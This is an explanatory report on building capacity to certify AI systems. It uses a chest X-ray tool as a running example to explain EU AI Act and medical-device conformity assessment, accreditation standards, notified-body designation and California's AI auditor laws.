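# Building the capacity to certify AI systems, and whether it can be reused to oversee frontier AI

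## What is AI certification, and what does the capacity to do it consist of?

AI certification is a formal statement, by a body independent of the developer, that an AI system or the organisation behind it meets a stated set of requirements. It is one form of AI assurance, which means checking claims about an AI system or its developer and reporting, with evidence, how far others can rely on them. Governments and industries have certified electrical goods, aircraft and medical devices for decades, and have built up the laboratories, inspectors and approval bodies to do it. Most of this capacity is new for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, of which a relatively small share were independent third-party firms.

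*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, found that writers on AI often treat auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and assurance as the same thing. To keep the terms apart, suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and flags those that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first.

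### The terms, applied to the X-ray tool

In an evaluation, a hospital researcher runs the tool on several thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and counts the collapsed lungs it misses. This produces a miss rate, but nobody has yet said what miss rate would be acceptable.

An audit starts from a requirement. For example, a tool that detects collapsed lungs might have to miss no more than five in a hundred, and the company that makes it might have to investigate every miss that a hospital reports. The auditor gathers test results, complaint files and interviews, and judges how far the tool and the company meet these requirements. In *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the requirements have to exist before the audit begins, since otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect. *Toward Third-Party Assurance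 of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more narrowly, for a check on a system's outcomes, usually after deployment and somewhat punitive. It uses "assurance" for work that also covers how people built the system and aims to improve it. Certifiers use the broader ISO sense, in which an audit can also examine a process or a whole management system.

Conformity assessment is any activity that shows whether something meets specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection, audit, certification and accreditation. An assessment may find that the X-ray tool fails, but if the tool passes, someone may issue a statement saying so, which ISO calls an attestation. An attestation is called a declaration if the manufacturer issues it and a certification if an independent body does. In accreditation, an accreditor does not assess the X-ray tool itself but attests that a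 laboratory or certifier is competent to do defined work, such as testing medical software.

Under these definitions, a good test report is not a certificate. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US standards agency NIST, explains that testing supplies evidence for an attestation but does not include one. ISO notes that an attestation does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee, so a patient whose collapsed lung the tool missed could not make a claim based on the certificate alone.

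Sources also define independence differently. In ISO's scheme, a first party is the organisation that provides the product, and a consultant who works under the manufacturer's control still counts as first-party. A second party has a user's interest in the product, like a hospital that tests the tool before buying it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of AI assurance as a profession, counts an assessor as a third party only if it has no contract with the company under assessment, and as a second party if it has one. A certifier hired by the X-ray company would therefore be a third party under ISO's definition but a second party under the study's. EU product law follows ISO's usage, so a "third-party" label on a European certificate means that the manufacturer does not control the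 certifier, though it may pay the certifier.

### From requirement to certificate

The process begins with a law or a standard that sets the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps recommend that requirements specify how a product performs rather than how its maker designs it, so that the standard does not block better designs. They also warn against gaps in what a standard covers. A coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot show that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. A standard for the X-ray tool that covered only its accuracy on clear images would have the same defect, since hospitals also produce blurred ones.

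Next, either an accreditor must approve the assessor or a public authority must designate it under a particular law. Either way, the approval covers only specified kinds of work, so a body approved only to assess electrical safety cannot certify diagnostic software. In the EU, a national authority designates and monitors the assessors, which are then called notified bodies.

The assessor then collects evidence about the X-ray tool through tests, inspections and audits. ISO divides the rest of the process into separate stages: a reviewer considers whether the evidence is adequate, someone uses that review to decide whether the tool meets the requirements, and the body then issues the certificate. A certificate can come with limits or conditions. Under Article 56 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a notified body may restrict a device's intended purpose to certain groups of patients, or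 require the manufacturer to carry out further clinical follow-up. If the X-ray company had tested its tool almost entirely on adults, the certifier could restrict its intended purpose to adult patients.

After issuing a certificate, the certifier repeats some of these checks to keep it valid, a step called surveillance. Carnahan and Phelps describe how US certifiers of radio transmitters must retest samples of products they have certified and report every year to the communications regulator. Software complicates surveillance because the manufacturer can change the product overnight at every hospital that uses it. The EU's AI Act addresses this with the concept of a "substantial modification", a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on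 AI*, 2026, a law firm's edition of the current text). A retrained X-ray model may or may not count as substantially modified, depending on what the company had planned for and shown to the assessor.

Certificates under the AI Act also expire, after up to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers and up to four for systems on a separate list of high-risk uses, though both kinds can be extended, according to the European Commission's official page *Article 44*. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate unless the provider corrects the fault, and the provider can appeal. Much of this has yet to start. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, described in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed many of the high-risk duties, and those for AI in regulated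 products now apply from August 2028.

### What a certificate or an evaluation leaves unknown

Management-system certification covers an organisation's policies and procedures and whether its staff follow them. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, and UKAS, the British national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies against it. Such a certificate would show that the X-ray company has a working procedure for handling reports of missed diagnoses, but not how many diagnoses the tool misses. Good procedures presumably make good products more likely. However, Kim and colleagues, whose method assesses both, say they have not established a causal link, and describe process and outcomes as "complementary but incomplete signals".

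Product certification assesses the tool itself for its intended purpose. It doesn't establish how well the tool performs when a doctor uses it for something else, or when a hospital's scanners differ from those in the test data. There is also a more fundamental limit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that engineers who certify critical systems traditionally require a near-complete understanding of how the critical components behave, which is considered infeasible for AI. A certifier can follow the logic of a conventional heart-monitor alarm, but has to rely much more on test statistics for a neural network that reads X-rays. Those statistics are reliable only to the extent that the test cases resemble the patients later examined.

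An evaluation gives direct evidence of how a model behaved under the test conditions. Its breadth determines what it leaves unknown. Bogen describes a spectrum from open-ended exploration, which can reveal harms nobody had thought of, to measurement against a single defined benchmark, which gives a clear result that people can act on but may miss everything else. Bogen also asks evaluators to state which version of the system they examined and to set the threshold for concern before running the test. Without a threshold, a company could call a miss rate of four per cent excellent while a critic calls it dangerous. Even a good evaluation gives little evidence of whether the company would act on a bad result.

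### The five parts of capacity

Certifying one X-ray tool takes some experts and a few months. The capacity to certify is the ability to do this repeatedly, for many products, to a standard that outsiders have reason to trust. This capacity has five parts.

The first is people. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who agreed that assurance work needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. Assessing the X-ray tool also requires someone who understands radiology. The UK government estimates that the British AI assurance sector employs about 12,500 people, and reports that firms struggle to find staff with the full mix of skills. A consortium launched in June 2026 is to draw up a skills framework in its first year, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement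 from the technology trade association techUK.

People need test procedures, reference data, pass marks and audit rules to work with. These methods and standards tend to come before certification. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) drew on interviews with experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of the system to mature. CDEI, then the UK government's centre for data ethics, still argued for starting the discussion about AI certification early. The government's later roadmap was more cautious, warning that certifying assurance methods now could suggest a consensus among experts that does not exist.

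Authorised bodies are the organisations accredited or designated for a defined scope, and the accreditors and authorities that approve and supervise them. This part of the capacity can lag well behind the market. Certificates of competence in AI assurance were already on sale in Britain in September 2025, but the government found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

The fourth part is money, which has to cover the fees for each assessment and the cost of keeping staff and laboratories ready between assessments. Weak demand is a common complaint. In Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, 52% of attendees at a workshop on assurance named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. This is limited evidence because the attendees chose to be there, but the UK government also judged that the market incentives to invest in new assurance methods were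 weak, and set up an £11 million fund for such methods.

The last part of the capacity is access, backed by legal powers. Depending on the service, an assessor may need anything from a company's documents to the inner workings of its model and its training data. Companies hold back for fear of losing trade secrets, and sometimes because they have no established way to record what the assessor asks for. Where the law requires a certificate before sale, the X-ray company has a strong reason to open its files, because the certifier can refuse the certificate if it doesn't. Without such a law, an assessor depends on the company's goodwill or a contract.

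### What carry-over means

Carry-over means reusing people, methods, organisations, funding or powers from one kind of assessment in another. It comes in degrees. The practical test is whether reuse saves time or money compared with building the same thing from scratch, without making the assessment worse. How the test applies depends on which of these is being reused.

| Part | It carries over if | It does not if |
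|---|---|---|
| People | an assessor of medical AI can do useful work on a frontier model after modest retraining | the work calls for skills that take years to learn |
| Methods and standards | the same procedure gives a valid answer about the new system | the procedure presupposes one defined use and a known pass mark |
| Authorised bodies | an authority can widen a body's existing scope | the body lacks the security, independence or competence for the new work |
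| Money | the same fees or public funds can support both kinds of work | the law or the customer ties the money to product files |
| Access and legal powers | the powers reach the new developer's models and records | the powers stop at products on the market |

Some of these parts can serve only one field at a time. Two fields can use the same written standard, but an engineer who moves to frontier AI work stops certifying medical devices, and the queue of devices awaiting certification grows.

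Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them, differs from the X-ray tool in ways that affect every row of the table. The X-ray tool has one intended purpose, so the assessor knows what to test and what counts as failure. A frontier model may be used both to write software and to answer medical questions, by customers the developer has never met. Groves and colleagues conclude that generative AI will need its own assurance methods for this reason. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, described assurance for large language models as still in its infancy, while some mechanisms were already usable for narrower AI. Overseers may also want to know what a frontier developer does with a model internally before releasing it to customers, but the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before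 a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A product certifier ultimately grants or refuses a certificate, whereas one proposal for frontier audits would use four AI Assurance Levels to grade the confidence that an audit can provide.

Countries are now paying to build all five parts for products like the X-ray tool. How much of this could they also use to oversee frontier AI and its developers, and how much would they have to build separately?

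## What happens when a single-purpose AI product is certified?

The company behind the X-ray tool already has to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and from August 2028 it will also have to comply with the AI Act. One notified body can assess the tool against both laws, according to guidance from MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, reports that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept this combined procedure. For the company, AI certification therefore mostly extends a process that device makers already go through.

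### The X-ray tool's assessment

The company first works out the tool's risk class. The Johner Institute, which publishes guidance for device makers, quotes Rule 11 of the MDR, which determines the class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa. It moves to class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A collapsed lung can kill a patient who waits too long, so a high class is plausible for the X-ray tool. The company might argue for a lower class because a radiologist still reads every image, and the notified body would have to judge that argument. The Johner Institute thinks Rule 11 could further undermine Europe's capacity for innovation.

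The class also decides whether the tool counts as high-risk under the AI Act. BSI (2025), a certification company that is itself a notified body, explains that devices in class IIa and above need assessment by a notified body under the MDR, and that an AI product is automatically high-risk if it needs third-party assessment under one of the listed EU product laws. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the coordination group's FAQ, notes that the AI Act does not change the device's class.

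Next, the company assembles a technical file. It describes the tool's intended purpose and design, the risks the company identified and the tests it ran. The AI Act also requires evidence about training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. OpenRegulatory advises that manufacturers can add this to their existing file, provided they cover both sets of requirements in full. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act.

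The notified body's auditors then examine the company's quality management system, the procedures it uses to design, test, release and monitor its products. For AI, this includes how staff manage data and control changes to the model, according to BSI. An auditor might pick one hospital's complaint that the product missed a collapsed lung and check the records to see who investigated it, what they concluded and whether anything changed.

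Other reviewers study the data and the clinical evidence. Notified bodies have written a 28-page list of questions for this, IG-NB and Team-NB's *Questionnaire* (2024). It is based on earlier versions that Germany's notified bodies drafted alone.

Suppose the company claims that its tool misses no more than 5% of collapsed lungs. Neither the MDR nor the AI Act sets a figure, so the company chooses the limit and has to justify it, perhaps by comparison with how often radiologists miss the same condition. It tests the tool on 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, and the tool misses 16, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 2.5% to 6.4%, so the test does not rule out a rate above the limit. If the tool also missed 4% in a test of 2,000 cases, the interval would run from about 3.2% to just under 5%. A reviewer would also want the results broken down. If 100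 of those 2,000 images came from portable scanners, used for patients too ill to go to the X-ray room, and the tool missed 15 of them, its miss rate for those patients would be 15%.

The amended Article 43 also brings parts of the AI Act's Annex VII into the assessment of medical devices. Under that annex, the notified body can see the training, validation and test data if it needs to, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the company's. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the company must retrain the tool before applying again.

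The assessor may have less evidence to examine when it reviews checks for bias. The company is allowed to process sensitive personal data to find out whether the tool misses more collapsed lungs in one ethnic group, if synthetic or anonymised data are not enough. The amended Act forbids the company to pass those data to other parties and requires it to delete them after correcting the bias. A notified body that arrived later might therefore have to rely on the company's own record of the analysis.

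If the reviewers are satisfied, the notified body issues its certificate. The manufacturer itself then legally declares the tool compliant by signing a declaration of conformity, and puts the CE mark on it. Under the MDR, auditors return at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The manufacturer must also follow a plan for monitoring the tool in use. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the AI Act's version of this plan.

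A company will soon want to retrain its certified tool. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, under the coordination group's guidance, changes planned in advance are not substantial modifications and need no new assessment if the company showed its plan to the assessor. For instance, the company could plan to retrain the tool every three months on images from the same types of scanner, and to release a new version only if it misses at most 4% of a fixed set of test cases. If the company later wanted the tool to detect lung tumours as well, it would need a new assessment because that would be a new intended purpose.

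### Who has to use an outside assessor

The MDR requires a notified body for the X-ray tool. Article 43 of the AI Act provides several routes for AI in other products and for stand-alone AI systems. The stand-alone systems are those on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The 2026 amendments rewrote the rules for products but did not change the routes for these eight areas.

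| Kind of system | Example | Who checks it against the AI Act before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Product that needs an outside assessor under its own safety law | The X-ray tool | A notified body, as part of the assessment that law already requires |
| Product whose safety law lets a maker that follows harmonised standards assess it | Some toys | The maker, if it has also followed standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system |
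| Biometric system | Face recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has followed such standards; otherwise a notified body |
| System in any of the other seven areas | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance. Where standards are missing, the Commission can write "common specifications" that have the same effect. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

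In seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale, so the list creates less work for certifiers than it might suggest. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks its own quality system and technical file and signs its own declaration. An authority can investigate later, but that requires investigators rather than certifiers. For products, the Act mainly adds questions to assessments that would have happened anyway. Under the amended Article 43, manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment merely because a product contains a high-risk AI safety component, if the product's own law does not require it.

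The amendments may reduce the work further. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Needing an outside assessor only because of possible radio interference no longer makes a product high-risk. The Commission also has to specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the overlapping AI requirements.

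So the Act will probably expand the capacity of bodies that already certify products such as medical devices, but add little for assessing AI used in hiring, credit or education. Providers in those three fields can still hire an auditor voluntarily, and some customers may insist on it. Even so, public estimates of the number of "high-risk" systems are a poor guide to how many assessors the law will require.

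In one case, notified bodies would assess a system made by the developer of a general-purpose model. This happens when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs third-party assessment. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. The rule will cover few systems, because it excludes AI in regulated products and most stand-alone uses don't need third-party assessment. It would apply mainly to biometric systems, and the notified body would assess the system for its stated use rather than everything the underlying model can do.

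### The standards available in late 2026

The AI Act has one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system of a company that provides AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that wrote it, announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In between, the European Commission had to check that the standard accurately reflected the law, a step described in its *General FAQ*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists all the other standards that the Commission requested for high-risk AI as still in development.

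The missing standards concern the AI system itself. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists drafts on risk management, dataset quality, bias, cybersecurity, logging, transparency, human oversight and ways to measure the accuracy of computer vision. Nearly all of these would help someone assess the X-ray tool. The risk-management draft was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards institute. On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

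The gap affects who has to be assessed as well as how. EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but the self-assessment options in the table depend on standards for the requirements on risks, data, oversight and accuracy. Those standards do not exist yet, so a provider of face-recognition software cannot use them to avoid a notified body. It will be able to if they arrive before the rules for stand-alone systems start to apply in December 2027. New standards will make each assessment easier, but they will also let more providers do without a notified body. A notified body considering whether to hire a biometrics team therefore has to account for the fact that much of its market may disappear once the standards are finished.

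Without standards, assessors work from the text of the Act, which requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. For the X-ray tool, an assessor has to decide whether images from six hospitals in two countries are representative enough, and the company has to argue with evidence that they are, instead of citing a clause in a standard that it followed. Shared documents like the notified bodies' questionnaire can make the questions more uniform, but two assessors could still reach different answers. Team-NB expects the late standards to make assessments more complex, and warns of bottlenecks as the 2028 deadline approaches.

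Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The Commission points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can also voluntarily seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, whatever the risk.

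The certifier's auditors usually work in two stages. They first read the company's AI policy, its assessments of risks and of effects on people, and its list of chosen controls, with reasons for any it left out. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls to choose from, on matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. The auditors then interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

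The certificate reveals so little about a given model partly because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so there is no common pass mark. One company's X-ray tool might miss 2% of collapsed lungs and another's 12%, and both companies could hold the certificate if each had assessed the risk, approved its own limit and kept proper records. The certificate also covers a defined part of the organisation, which may run dozens of models, and auditors check only a sample of them. A model released the week after the audit falls under the same certificate, although no auditor has seen any evidence about it.

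Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on a German data-protection site, discusses ISO 42001 and EN 18286 as possible evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The two standards overlap, so a company with a working AI management system under ISO 42001 has presumably done part of the preparation for EN 18286. But only EN 18286 gives a presumption of compliance, and only for the quality system.

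### What a buyer can learn from a certificate

Buyers of AI often cannot tell a good product from a bad one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to this problem. Suppose a hospital would pay €100,000 for an X-ray tool that misses 2% of collapsed lungs and €40,000 for one that misses 12%. If the hospital cannot tell them apart and half the tools on sale are of each kind, it should offer at most €70,000, the average of the two. A company that has to charge €80,000 to cover the cost of the better tool then leaves the market. Once hospitals realise that only the worse tools remain, they offer €40,000. A certificate that distinguished the two tools would let the better tool's maker charge what it is worth.

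Papakonstantinou and colleagues also explain why companies don't publish the facts about their systems. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives material to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it, and it can avoid this by staying silent. Even if a company did publish, buyers could not check its claims. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The sample is small, and although the survey shows that investors could use a signal, it doesn't show that a certificate would be a good one.

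The objection is that certification rewards paperwork. In the hospital example, the certificate helps only if it is harder for the company with the worse tool to get. Testing both tools' miss rates against a common limit would make it harder. An audit of procedures might not, because both companies can write policies, train staff and keep records for about the same cost. If so, the hospital would be back to offering €70,000. Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour certification but share much of this worry. They criticise the field for concentrating on internal process, and warn that companies may aim only for the legal minimum. They want certifiers to check what happens after deployment, including whether a system does any good.

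This objection is strong against ISO/IEC 42001 but weaker against the medical-device procedure, in which reviewers examine clinical evidence and can refuse the certificate. A worse tool may well fail that review. But the result is still essentially a pass, perhaps with conditions, and two tools that meet the minimum can perform very differently. A hospital choosing between them would have to ask both companies for their miss rates, preferably on images from scanners like its own.

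## How does an organisation gain the authority to certify AI?

Under EU law, a certificate has legal effect only if it comes from a body that a public authority has designated for that kind of work. Publishing a critical report on an X-ray tool requires no such designation. Accreditation alone is not enough to give certificates legal effect, but it makes designation faster. A 40-person company in Lyon that has tested hospital software for years and now wants to certify AI would therefore probably seek accreditation first.

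### Standards for certifiers and laboratories

The standard the Lyon company has to meet depends on what it wants to vouch for. To certify other companies' management systems, for instance against ISO/IEC 42001, it must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which mainly concerns staff and impartiality. The company has to define the knowledge each task requires and show that its staff have it. The auditors who visit a client cannot also decide whether to certify it. If the company has advised a client on its management system, it must wait at least two years before certifying that system. It also has to audit each certified client every year and renew the certificate every three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, for example that auditors understand how developers build AI systems and what can go wrong with them, and that audits allow enough time for the systems the client runs.

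To certify the X-ray tool itself, the company would need to meet ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. It could not design, make or sell such tools, or advise the manufacturers it certifies. Someone who took no part in the evaluation would have to make the final decision. Any testing the company relied on, whether by its own staff or a subcontractor, would have to meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories.

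ISO/IEC 17025 is the most technical of these standards. It requires a laboratory to validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results, relate its measurements to an accepted reference and compare its results with those of other laboratories. A manufacturer's own laboratory can also be accredited if it shows that it works impartially.

These requirements come from physical measurement and are harder to apply to AI. A laboratory that tests weighing scales can relate its results to the kilogram. For the X-ray tool, the reference is a set of images labelled by radiologists, who make mistakes. Suppose a test set contains 400 images labelled as collapsed lungs, but 8 of them show healthy lungs. A tool that made no errors would appear to miss 2% of cases. The laboratory would have to estimate the labelling error, perhaps by having several more radiologists read the images, before it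 could compare the tool's miss rate with a 5% limit.

### Who accredits the accreditors?

Accreditors check one another against a standard for accreditors, ISO/IEC 17011. Staff from accreditors in other countries visit an accreditor, read its files and watch it assess a laboratory or certifier. In the EU, each member state may have only one national accreditation body, which must not make a profit or compete with the bodies it accredits. The Lyon company would apply to France's, COFRAC. In the United States, several private accreditors compete for customers.

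Accreditors that pass peer evaluation can sign mutual recognition agreements, in which they promise to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A French certifier can then use a test report from an accredited laboratory in Brazil without first investigating the laboratory. Two international associations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers, ran the global agreements for decades and have now merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation.

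Mutual recognition does not transfer legal powers. Customers across Europe may accept ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from a British certifier with UKAS accreditation, but that certifier cannot issue a certificate under the AI Act. Article 39 of the Act allows bodies from outside the EU to do so only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

Peer evaluation can show that an accreditor follows its procedures, but in a field as new as AI, the evaluators may know no more about the subject than the accreditor does. If few accreditors employ people who can judge a test of a neural network, they could approve each other's work and miss the same faults. More experience should reduce this problem.

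### Designation under the AI Act

Under Article 28 of the AI Act, a notifying authority, the national authority that designates notified bodies, cannot sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who assess an application cannot also decide on it. A member state can let its national accreditation body do the assessment and monitoring.

The Lyon company applies to the French authority. Article 29 requires it to describe the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It must include its accreditation certificate or, if it has none, enough documents for the authority to verify its competence and independence.

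Article 31 sets out the requirements the company must meet. It must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors cannot help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, and it cannot offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It needs liability insurance, suitable cybersecurity and procedures to keep clients' information confidential. It must have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data. It can subcontract some of the work, but only if its own staff know enough to judge what the subcontractor did.

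The Act does not specify how many specialists are enough or how to examine them, so the French and German authorities could reach different views of the same company. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on the competences of these bodies and the procedure for designating them, according to a list on IPEX, the document exchange for parliaments in the EU.

If the French authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relied on other documents. If nobody objects, the company becomes a notified body and can start work.

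The authority then monitors the company. If it loses its only radiology specialist or starts advising manufacturers, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the designation itself if France does not act. After a withdrawal, certificates that the company issued properly can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the AI systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The X-ray company could therefore have to find a new certifier quickly through no fault of its own.

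### What the 2026 amendments changed

Many of the organisations that will apply are already notified bodies under product laws such as the MDR. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act would have put them through a second designation procedure with much the same questions about independence, staff and quality management. To avoid this duplication, the European Union's amending regulation lets a body submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and go through a unified assessment. Bodies already designated under a product law can use the same procedure to add the AI Act, and can reuse the documents and certificates from their earlier designation. A body that works under several product laws applies only once, and its AI designation then covers all of them.

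The single application is available only where the product law itself provides for one, so amending the AI Act was not enough to create it in every sector. The new procedure should also keep "the same level of scrutiny", according to the recitals, which explain the regulation's aims. The procedure should save the Lyon company paperwork, but the company would still have to find people who understand AI.

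The amendments also temporarily let existing notified bodies assess AI in the products they already cover without a separate AI designation, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. These bodies must apply for a full designation by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe the temporary power as lasting 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin in August 2028. A body that applies on time but is still waiting that August could be left uncertain about its position, because the article sets a deadline for applying but does not specify what happens during a long wait. Certifiers of biometric systems cannot use this temporary route. They need a full designation, and the duties for those systems begin earlier, in December 2027.

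The number of designations under the AI Act is a poor measure of how many bodies could do the work now, because some bodies will work under the temporary route and notifying authorities have had the codes they must use to describe a designation's scope only since 27 July 2026.

EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, contains these codes in Annex XIV of the amended Act. There are 22, in three groups:

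- Eleven AIP codes each refer to a product law, such as the ones on toys, lifts or medical devices.
- Three AIB codes cover biometrics: remote identification, sorting people into categories, and emotion recognition.
- Eight AIH codes describe the technology, for instance systems that process images, systems that process text, and generative AI.

A body applies for codes that cover both the AI system's use and its technology. To assess the X-ray tool, the Lyon company would apply for AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. If the manufacturer later added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the company would probably also need AIH 0301, for generative AI. The numbering begins at AIP 0102 because the amendments took machinery out of this part of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I*, an online edition of the list of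 product laws, marks machinery as removed and now begins with toys.

The codes should stop a body that understands medical images from assessing a chatbot merely because both are medical devices. But the codes vary in breadth. Machine learning has five codes, while a single code covers every generative system, from an image generator to an assistant that answers medical questions. Agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, come under AIH 0401, a general code for emerging technologies. An authority would have to look closely at what an applicant can assess within such a broad code. The Commission can add or divide codes as the technology changes.

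The technology codes apply only together with a product or biometric code. Under AIH 0301, a body can therefore assess a medical device built on a general-purpose model, but Annex XIV has no code for the model on its own. The EU could not designate the Lyon company to certify a frontier model, however competent the company became.

### California's two laws

US states have begun to recognise AI assessors, though they have no product-safety system like the EU's. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. SB 813 creates a designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

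SB 813 leaves most of the requirements for independent verification organisations (IVOs) to California's Government Operations Agency. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must at least consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO can charge that company a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

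Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. This lets the system adapt as testing improves, but two IVOs with the same designation could test the same model in quite different ways. How comparable their results are will depend on how strictly the agency reviews the proposals.

No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have gone much further by letting the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models against requirements they set themselves, and could have withdrawn the certificates. In one version, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable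 care unless the injured person proved otherwise. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version would have had a state commission write both minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards".

The legislature dropped all of this and changed what counts as an audit. An earlier definition covered whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final one covers the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. This moves the audit closer to management-system certification, which is a weak guide to how a model behaves. The definition of an IVO still refers to expertise in assessing a system's risks, so an IVO could offer more than an audit of internal controls and processes if a customer wanted it.

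AB 1405 is less selective about who may audit but stricter about how they do it. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California must first register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, a list of the laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. The agency publishes this information but does not have to test whether the auditor is competent. The law makes the auditor responsible for assigning people with the necessary skills.

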